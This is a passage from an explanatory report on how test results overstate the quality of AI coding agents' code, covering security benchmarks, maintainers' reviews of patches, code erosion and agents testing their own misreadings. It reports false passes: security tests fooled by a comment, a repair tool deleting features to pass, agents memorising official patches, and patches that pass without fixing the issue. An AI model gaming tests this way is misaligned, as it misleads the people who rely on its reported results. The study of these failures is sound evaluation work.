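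*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. It builds three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the functions where the vulnerability used to be. In the next, it writes whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, or all of it if the project is small. The specification describes what the software should do but gives no advice about security. After the agent stops, a separate machine runs held-out functional and security test suites.

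| Model | Passes functional tests | Passes both suites | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

According to the published counts, Claude Fable 5 attempted 450 tasks. Its code passed the security suite on 114 of them, and 113 of those solutions also passed the functional suite. Of the 336 that failed the security suite, 297 passed the functional one. In the notation of Bayes' rule used earlier, with "correct" now meaning secure, s is 0.99 and f is 0.88. A functional pass therefore raises the probability that the code is secure only from 25.3% to 27.6%.

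One task asked for a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of YAML files, a common text format. The YAML library's default parser will create any type of object that a file names, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server run code. Kimi-K3 used this parser. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault in how the service handled corrupt archives, but none of the checks tried a malicious file. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe parser and passed both suites.

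Some weaknesses were much more common than others. Across the six models, 34% of attempts passed both suites when the weakness involved memory safety, such as reading beyond the end of a list. A careful programmer often checks for this anyway when writing the loop. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something for them, and 0.7% for code that reveals information it should withhold.

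The forgery cases included LocalAI, an application that runs AI models on a user's own machine. It can load a model description from an address that the user supplies, and an address beginning with `file://` makes the server read a file from its own disk. The correct code checks that the file is inside the models directory. The specification required the function to read the file but did not say which files were allowed, and all six models wrote code that would read any file on the server. The secure version satisfies the same specification. People could reasonably blame the specification for omitting the restriction, but someone who asks for a feature may not know enough about attacks to include it.

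These percentages do not estimate how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, and every task in both benchmarks involves code that somebody had already got wrong. Many everyday changes, such as correcting a label, give an attacker nothing to exploit. Several members of the research team also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications. It came third of the six, so there is no obvious sign that this role helped its score.

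### Security tests that a comment could satisfy

Most of the 150 vulnerabilities came from an existing collection, CVE-Factory, which supplied tests for each one. Wu and colleagues found that many of its security tests never attacked the program. They searched the source file for a keyword or an error message that appeared in the official fix. A test of this kind for the order lookup might search for `email = ?`, and it would accept the following function:

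```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    # SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE email = ?
    query = "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

In one case from the collection, adding a single comment line to a vulnerable function was enough to pass the whole suite. Python ignores comments, so the function was as vulnerable as before.

Five security experts, assisted by an AI agent, rewrote the tests so that each one attacked the running program and checked the result. They checked the new tests by pasting every line of the official fix into the vulnerable code as a comment. If this version passed the security tests, they dropped the task.

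Security tests can also reject safe code if they accept only the official fix. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the SusVibes security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on one solution. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that a public SusVibes test for Django checks whether the code calls a defensive helper function. Some code that failed the SusVibes security tests may therefore be safe.

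Most attacks fail against a program that doesn't run, so these benchmarks give credit only for passing both the functional and security suites. When Wu and colleagues submitted unfinished projects with no code added, a few passed the security suite, mostly because the service could not start. The researchers removed those tasks. This is the reverse of the problem with Kali, the repair tool that passed functional tests by deleting features.

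Even a sound security suite includes only a few attacks. The Last Secure Code Benchmark has a median of five tests per vulnerability, and these check for the weakness in the original code. Code that passes may contain a different vulnerability, so the true share of secure solutions could be lower than the table shows. Writing good attacks is also slow. The experts spent 20 to 45 minutes reviewing each case, even though they already knew the flaw and had the fix, neither of which is available to a maintainer who receives a new patch.

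### Scores from newer models

Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, has run SusVibes on newer agents and publishes a leaderboard. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) gives results from March, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) adds results from April, and its *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* (2026) covers a model released in September. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

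| Model and coding tool | Passes functional tests | Passes both | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor (March 2026) | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From the first row to the second, functional scores rose by half while security got worse. Security has since improved quickly, but most working solutions still fail the security tests. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Endor Labs described its version as having 200 tasks and the rows differ in tools as well as models.

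Some of the security passes were also false. In *Recall, Not Reasoning*, a post for Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) found that some agents had scored well because they had memorized the official patch, as some models had done with SWE-bench, or had found traces of it in the files they were given. The gap between functional and secure results remained after the company corrected the scores. Memorization can also lower a score. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability.

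Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* finds much less progress, with an average security pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in its first report. The tests use 80 short coding tasks, which are suitable for comparing many models but are very different from changes to a large project. Veracode also sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written code needs checking.

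The nearly constant average may not reflect how recent models perform. According to Veracode's press release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the 56% covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began. If it pools all those results, one year's new models could hardly change it. Of the 11 models in Veracode's latest round, six scored between 50% and 53%, below the long-run average, while the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

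The flaws that models avoid most often also differ between the two sets of tests. The models Veracode tested passed 83% of SQL injection tasks but 15% of cross-site scripting tasks, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 24% of working solutions resisted SQL injection and 35% resisted cross-site scripting. This may be because models know the standard defence in a short, familiar query but miss it in less familiar settings. For example, a question mark can stand for an email address in a query, but not for the name of the column by which a user wants to sort. A model's pass rate on one set of injection tasks therefore poorly predicts its rate on another.

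### When the request mentions security

Agents write safer code when asked to. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one added sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-Sol passed both suites rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 rose from 21.3% to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max from 22.0% to 37.6%, and none of the three lost more than 1.5 percentage points on the functional tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The gains show that part of the original gap came from models omitting defences they were able to write. But all four still failed on more than half of the tasks, and the added sentence made little difference to server-side request forgery or exposed information.

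An earlier experiment found smaller gains. The SusVibes agents' instructions already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks on which it passed both the functional and security tests rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more of the 186 tasks. The share on which it passed the functional tests fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the model had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, it passed both sets of tests on 14.5% of tasks, but its functional score dropped to 50.0%. Some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working.

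Models that reason before they answer also do somewhat better, averaging 56% in Veracode's results compared with 51% for other models. But more effort does not always help. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 and secured fewer tasks.

The highest scores come from agents asked only to find and repair vulnerabilities. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) made the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* by inserting new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects. An agent receives the project and a description of who might attack it and how, but no hint about what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. Its patch must block a set of attacks and pass tests of the project's normal functions. The researchers compared the results of these checks with the verdicts of AI judges and read the disputed cases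 themselves. They added attacks where the checks had accepted incomplete repairs and rewrote checks that had rejected sound ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of attempts and solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four tries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% of attempts, at an average cost of four cents each. The published scores count only patches that pass both kinds of check, so they do not show what share of working patches remained vulnerable.

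Finding an inserted flaw is a different task from writing new code and may be easier. Still, the results for the two models tested on both 2026 benchmarks are consistent with the effect of the reminder. Qwen3.8-Max passed both suites on 22.0% of the writing tasks without a reminder and 37.6% with one, and it repaired 45.4% of the inserted vulnerabilities. The figures for GLM-5.3 are 21.3%, 38.2% and 42.0%. A second pass by an agent told to look for vulnerabilities might therefore remove many that the first pass left in.

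Letting the agent run security tests while it works, as it already does with functional tests, might help more. SusVibes, CWE-bench and the Last Secure Code Benchmark all withhold their security tests until the agent has finished, so they cannot measure how much this would help. An agent can write its own attacks, but it may test only normal use, as Kimi-K3 did in its 33 checks.

These results don't show whether people write safer code than agents. SusVibes includes only features whose original version, written by a human programmer, passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. An agent that secures even a tenth of the features therefore does better than those original versions, but this comparison is unfair to people because it leaves out all the features they secured at the first attempt. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same new tasks, chosen without regard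 to who had failed them before.

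## Code that works today and is costly to change

Code can be correct and secure and still take the next person hours of extra work to change. Maintainability is how easily people can change existing software. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the international standard ISO 25010, which covers changes that improve a product, correct it or adapt it to new conditions. The paper also defines technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder or even impossible.

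A test runs the program as it is today, but poor maintainability costs little until somebody needs a change. Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery to France, 6 to Germany and 12 to anywhere else. It shows the total at the checkout and on the invoice. One programmer writes the charges into both functions:

```python
def checkout_total(price, country):
    if country == "FR":
        return price + 5
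    elif country == "DE":
        return price + 6
    return price + 12

def invoice_line(price, country):
    if country == "FR":
        return f"Total {price + 5}"
    elif country == "DE":
        return f"Total {price + 6}"
    return f"Total {price + 12}"
```

Another programmer puts the charges in a table that both functions use:

```python
DELIVERY = {"FR": 5, "DE": 6}

def checkout_total(price, country):
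    return price + DELIVERY.get(country, 12)

def invoice_line(price, country):
    return f"Total {checkout_total(price, country)}"
```

The shop has two tests:

```python
def test_checkout():
    assert checkout_total(20, "FR") == 25

def test_invoice():
    assert invoice_line(20, "DE") == "Total 26"
```

Both versions pass the tests, and they give the same answer for every price and country. Even a suite that covered every possible order could not distinguish them, so adding tests would not help here, although it would help with the century-year bug.

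Now the charge for Germany rises to 7 euros. In the version with the table, the programmer changes one number, and both the checkout and the invoice are right. `test_invoice` then fails until the programmer updates the old total in it. In the version with repeated charges, the programmer has to find both copies. Someone who changes only the checkout will charge the customer 27 euros and send an invoice for 26, and both tests will still pass. Two copies are easy to find, but a large program might have thirty, in files that different people wrote. In the formula of Catalini and colleagues, the feedback latency for this weakness is the time until someone next changes a delivery charge.

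### Patches that METR's staff would not merge

A maintainer who reads the patch can notice immediately that it will add work to each later change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared this kind of review with test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' held-out tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One also did not fully do what the task asked, which makes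 it a false pass of the kind described earlier.

In one task, an agent had to write a JavaScript function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. Its code sets `count` to one more than the length of a list, then checks whether `count` is zero, which is impossible. The check doesn't affect the output, so it can't make a test of the output fail, but later readers will have to work out what it is for.

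METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. Four passing patches from one model are too few to give a reliable rate, and the reviewers did not maintain either of the two projects. Both projects also have stricter standards than a lot of software needs.

### Maintainers review 296 patches

METR (2026) corrected several of these weaknesses in a larger study, published in March. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from pytest, and one from Sphinx (a documentation tool). They reviewed 296 patches that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, although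 they may have recognised an old patch or a model's style.

The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one issue. Correcting for wrongly failed patches at that rate hardly changed the results.

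The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. Most of the rest were nearly acceptable, and on average the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% ready. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

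After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's published counts imply that the models passed the tests in roughly 56% of attempts, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, or 31% after the adjustment. Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted a little over a third of the AI patches and about two-thirds of the human ones.

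The baseline of 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard errors don't include the resulting uncertainty. If the true figure were 61% or 75%, about one standard error either way, the gap would still be large, at about 22 or 28 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

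Not all of the gap is about maintainability. Some reviewers rejected patches because they did not fix the issue or because they broke other code, and the reasons changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 had few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.
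- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Claude models.

The automated score also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. Leaving out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it was released, reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. The study is therefore strong evidence that a gap existed but weak evidence that it was growing.

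METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But an agent had only one attempt and received no comments, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Maintainers may also change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

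There is some evidence that newer models design software better when design is the whole task. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), a model has to redesign the part of a document editor that lets several people write at once, because that part kept crashing. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. This is one company's benchmark with one task, so it is weak evidence about ordinary patches. But the improvement between models is large enough that METR's 24 points may no longer hold for the best of them.

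### Agents that extend their own code

In SWE-bench, an agent adds one patch to a project that people have designed and maintained. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own code. The results below are for a later version of the benchmark, which has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The first version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.

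One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Find exact text and simple patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match the structure of code, and not just its text.
4. Select particular parts of the code and correct them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that hardcodes the `.py` file extension in its main function can pass every test at the first checkpoint. At the second, it has to restructure that function before it can add support for another language. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and any files it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do and leaves the design to the agent. The tests are hidden from the agent, and from the second checkpoint on, they include all earlier tests.

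Orlanski and colleagues measure the code in two ways. The first, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, CC, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. `checkout_total` has a CC of 3 in the version with repeated charges and 1 in the version with the table. Each function f then gets a complexity mass:

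mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and ten 16-line functions, each with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 12 each, so the program's erosion is 200 / 320, or about 0.63. Splitting the large function into pieces with a CC of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero, even if the program still did exactly the same thing.

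The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. One such pattern is `a < b and b < c`, which can be written in Python as `a < b < c`. Verbosity is meant to count duplication like the repeated delivery charges.

No agent in the paper solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints and all the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, at 66.8%. Some mistakes lower the 14.8% figure several times, because an error at the second checkpoint can cause failures at every later one.

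As the agents added features, erosion rose in 77% of their attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its `main()` function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of moving the shared steps into a separate function.

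The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. These averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while the agents' code averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Popularity made little difference, as projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) had an erosion of 0.33. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average.

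The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in verbosity, because the researchers based their list of wasteful patterns on habits they had seen in agents' code. A list based on people's bad habits might flag more human code. They also report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human ones, and erosion five times as fast. But they measured the agents' growth per checkpoint and the human programmers' growth per commit. A checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while a commit is a saved change that may correct only one line.

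Orlanski and colleagues then gave three GPT models a list of wasteful habits to avoid. This lowered verbosity by 28% to 36% and erosion by 34% to 58%. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's code had an average erosion of 0.21, lower than that of the human projects. Quality started higher but in most cases still declined from one checkpoint to the next, though GPT-5.4's code improved.

The cleaner programs did not pass more tests. GPT-5.5 solved 18 of the 196 checkpoints with the instructions and 29 without them. If tangled code were the main reason agents failed at later checkpoints, cleaner code should have helped. Perhaps the instructions distracted the models from the specification, or a handful of checkpoints is too few for bad structure to matter much. Either way, the benchmark shows that agents' code scores worse on these measures, but not how much harder that code is to change.

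Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark, has a *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard that adds newer models. The leaderboard's figures for GPT-5.5 match the paper's, so the scores should be comparable.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 human projects, average | 0.19 | 0.34 | not applicable |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with a list of habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
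| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.24 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.16 | 0.56 | 16.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project's, but it puts more of its complexity into large functions. At medium effort, Astra's verbosity rises to 0.23 and its erosion to 0.70. The share of checkpoints solved has barely changed since GPT-5.5.

### Another programmer takes over

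Timing people while they change the code measures maintainability more directly. Borg and colleagues did this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 other people each received one of these programs at random and had to extend it without AI. A solution counted only if it passed the acceptance tests, so all the code the second group inherited had passed them.

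The people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The finished programs had nearly the same average CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains known signs of hard-to-read code. The average was 8.49 for programs that began with AI assistance and 8.44 for the rest.

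This experiment is the best available evidence against the view that AI assistance makes code harder to maintain, because it directly measures the effort of changing code and assigns the code at random. But it was too small to rule out moderate harm. The researchers calculated that it had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. Of the people who extended AI-assisted programs, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others, but they were also more likely to simplify one (20% compared with 9%).

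A larger codebase may also be harder to maintain, which the scores don't reflect. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and still had the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase. The score is an average over files, so it doesn't fall just because there is more code to maintain. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that developed CodeHealth, though this doesn't affect the completion times.

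The experiment took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. A developer who reads each suggestion can reject the bad ones, and some participants described doing so. One with 30 years of experience had to keep reminding the assistant to follow current practice. The results are therefore consistent with METR's and with those of SlopCodeBench, where agents worked alone. AI-written code may be about as easy to maintain as other code when a competent person supervises it closely, but that supervision takes some of the time that the tests were supposed to save.

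### Projects before and after they adopted AI

Other researchers have followed real projects for months. *Echoes of AI* summarises one such study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which examined 806 GitHub projects around the time they began using Cursor, an AI code editor. The study compared them with similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, to avoid mistaking changes that affected all projects for effects of the tool. After adoption, developers added code much faster, but code complexity and warnings from an automatic code checker also rose substantially.

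These were totals for the whole project. A project that adds code faster will usually have more warnings and complexity even if the new code is as good as the old. More code still takes more work to maintain, but a rise in the totals doesn't prove that the code got worse.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) gives some evidence that volume is not the whole explanation. It used the same kind of comparison, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. Warnings rose by about 18%, and cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to understand, rose by about 39%. Agents greatly sped up work only in projects that had shown no sign of using AI before. In projects that already used AI editors, agents added little output or sped up work only briefly, but the quality measures still worsened.

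GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding assistant, had a smaller effect on the work needed to get a patch accepted. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared open-source projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. After Copilot's introduction, the supported projects added 17.7% more lines of code, and rework on pull requests rose by 2.4% after adjusting for the number of pull requests. That increase is modest, but experienced developers may do most of the extra work because they review and correct other people's code.

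*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the most recent of these studies, was more favourable, finding no evidence that code quality had broadly deteriorated in open-source projects after they adopted AI. It judged quality by defect-related activity, how often changes touched the tests, and whether automatic builds and tests succeeded. These are reasonable signs of whether the software works, but code with the delivery charges written in two places could do well on all of them. Projects also took substantially longer to resolve issues after adoption, which could mean the code had become harder to change. But the average number of source-code commits fell from 13.4 to 4.7, so the developers may have been spending less time on these projects.

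## Requirements that nobody wrote into the tests

Every test needs an expected result, and somebody has to know what it should be. Researchers call a reliable source of right answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the research, says that the inputs are usually easy to set up and the oracle is the difficult part. Anyone can look up the leap years for the calendar function, but perhaps only the people who want a piece of business software know what it should do. Developers often have no detailed specification, as *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) notes, so they have to judge the program's behaviour by hand.

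### A refund that needs a manager's approval

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to automate its refunds. The request says that customers can get back some or all of what they paid for an order, but never more. The agent writes this function:

```python
def refund(paid, refunded, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or refunded + amount > paid:
        return "rejected"
    return "sent"
```

Here `paid` is what the customer paid for the order, `refunded` is what the shop has already returned, and `amount` is the new refund, all in euros. The shop has two tests:

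```python
def test_ordinary_refund():
    assert refund(paid=80, refunded=0, amount=30) == "sent"

def test_refund_exceeds_payment():
    assert refund(paid=80, refunded=60, amount=30) == "rejected"
```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the new refund function. But the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over 500 euros. The staff have always taken large refunds to the manager, so nobody thought to mention the rule, and the function will send a 900-euro refund without approval.

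A tester might try a refund of 900 euros and see nothing wrong, because the request allows it. Comparing the calendar function with a correct calendar would expose the century-year bug, but running the refund function on every possible input would reveal no problem unless someone who knew about the approval rule checked the results.

Automatic sources of right answers, called oracles, don't help here either. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) summarises a survey by Barr and colleagues that divides them into specified, derived and implicit oracles. A specified oracle comes from a statement of requirements, but the shop's request leaves the rule out. A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program, but the staff used to pay refunds by hand, so there is no earlier version. An implicit oracle detects faults that would be wrong in almost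 any program, such as a crash, but this function doesn't crash.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, borrow an older formula that shows where the failure lies. R is what the requester needs, S is the written specification, W is what everyone assumes about the setting, and P is the program. The work succeeds if

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

The first condition means that, when the assumptions hold, any program that satisfies the written specification will give the requester what they need. The second means that the program satisfies that specification. The refund function meets the second condition, but the first fails because the approval rule is part of what the requester needs (R) but not part of the specification (S). Tests based on the specification can check only the second condition.

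### Unrecorded rules, ambiguous requests and mistaken tests

People in the organisation know the approval rule, but it isn't in the repository, the store of code and documents that the agent can read. The agent can learn the rule only by asking someone who knows it.

Suppose someone now adds a sentence to the request: "Refunds over 500 euros need a manager's approval." A customer who paid 2,000 euros has already received a refund of 400 and asks for another 300. If the limit applies to each payment, the shop can send the money without approval. If it applies to the whole order, the refunds total 700 euros and a manager has to approve the second one. Two people at the shop may disagree about which reading is right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's or user's oracle, their judgment of what the software should do, may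 differ from another's. A careful reader can notice the ambiguity without inside knowledge, but needs the requester to settle it.

A programmer can also turn a clear rule into the wrong test:

```python
def test_approval_limit():
    assert refund(paid=800, refunded=0, amount=500) == "needs approval"
```

Suppose a rule requires approval for refunds "over 500" euros, but a test expects approval for a refund of exactly 500. The test rejects correct code and accepts code with the limit in the wrong place. Anyone who compares the test with the request can find the mistake. *SpecGuard* (2026) collected 22 real conflicts of this kind from issues and pull requests in Python projects, dated January to September 2026. The search used phrases such as "wrong assertion", so the collection doesn't show how common such tests are. The paper's automatic tool recognised the conflict in nine cases, reported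 no conflict in one and reached no conclusion in twelve.

### Recording a correction

Suppose the manager notices the 900-euro refund and complains in a chat, and the agent adds the missing check. Months later, another agent that has never seen the chat rewrites the refund code. If it drops the check, no test will fail.

Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, argue that a repository cannot reject the same mistake twice if the rule exists only in conversation. They propose recording each such correction as an "accepted counterexample":

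1. An expert sees a wrong result and corrects it.
2. The person responsible for the rules approves the correction, along with the narrowest general rule that it justifies.
3. The agent adds the rule to a written description of the program, called the sketch, and changes the code.
4. A program reruns this case and a selection of earlier ones and compares the results with the approved answers.
5. A person or a capable AI model checks the same results against the sketch.

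The written rule matters because a test gives only an example of it. If the shop adds a test that a 900-euro refund needs approval, code with a limit of 800 euros will pass. The next programmer can't tell from the test that the limit should be 500.

Castle and Rubeck demonstrated the method on one invented application with one small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Eight of 14 candidate cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. They compared three ways of using the eight corrections, and all three produced programs that passed those eight cases. On 21 withheld cases, the program based on replaying the examples passed 14, while one rebuilt from the sketch passed 17. A difference of three cases in one run could easily be due to chance. But the replay-based program failed a third of the withheld cases after passing every corrected example, so the examples alone had not conveyed all the rules.

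### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. Suppose the shop's finance department means the 500-euro limit to apply to the whole order, but the agent applies it to each payment:

```python
def refund(paid, refunded, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or refunded + amount > paid:
        return "rejected"
    if amount > 500:
        return "needs approval"
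    return "sent"
```

def test_large_refund():
    assert refund(paid=2000, refunded=0, amount=900) == "needs approval"

def test_second_refund():
    assert refund(paid=2000, refunded=400, amount=300) == "sent"
```

Both tests pass, but the second has the wrong expected result. Someone from finance would have written "needs approval" there, and the test would have failed. The agent could write a hundred more tests without finding the error, because it would work out every expected result from the same misreading.

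A simple model shows how much this weakens a passing result as evidence. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 requests, each with one right and one wrong reading, and chooses the wrong one 20% of the time. Assume the code and tests always match their writer's reading, so the tests pass whenever both follow the same reading. A separate tester also misreads 20% of requests. In the middle row below, the tester copies the agent's reading half the time and otherwise reads the request independently.

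| Source of the tests | Right code passes | Wrong code passes | Tests fail | Passing code that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% |
| Tester who copies half the time | 720 | 120 | 160 | 86% |
| The agent itself | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

Before any tests, 80% of the programs are right. Among programs that pass an independent tester's tests, 94% are right, compared with 80% of those that pass the agent's own tests. The independent tests fail 320 programs, half of them correct, and someone has to find out whether the agent or the tester misread the request. The model leaves out slips, such as typing 5,000 instead of 500, which the agent's own tests could catch.

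Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give an example from Django. An agent had to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. It added a check that the value was in `(True, False)` and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepted 1, and the project's official test failed. A test that tried only a word such as "yes" would have passed.

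### How often agents' tests share their errors

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own tests with held-out tests. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked on 73 features, each in two to ten stages. The code passed the held-out tests of new behaviour in 50.4% of all stages, in 52.7% of those where the agent's last test run had passed, and in 45.2% of those where it had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the rates were 68.6% after a pass and 68.1% after a failure.

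If "correct" means that the code passes the held-out tests, then by Bayes' rule, passing the agent's own tests multiplied the odds that the code was correct by about 1.1. Passing the suite in the first worked example, where s is 0.95 and f is 0.3, would multiply them by about 3.2. Errors carried over from earlier stages explain many of the failures, but they do not explain why the agent's own tests were weak evidence. When one stage had passed the held-out tests, the next stage passed them 70.2% of the time overall and 71.3% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed.

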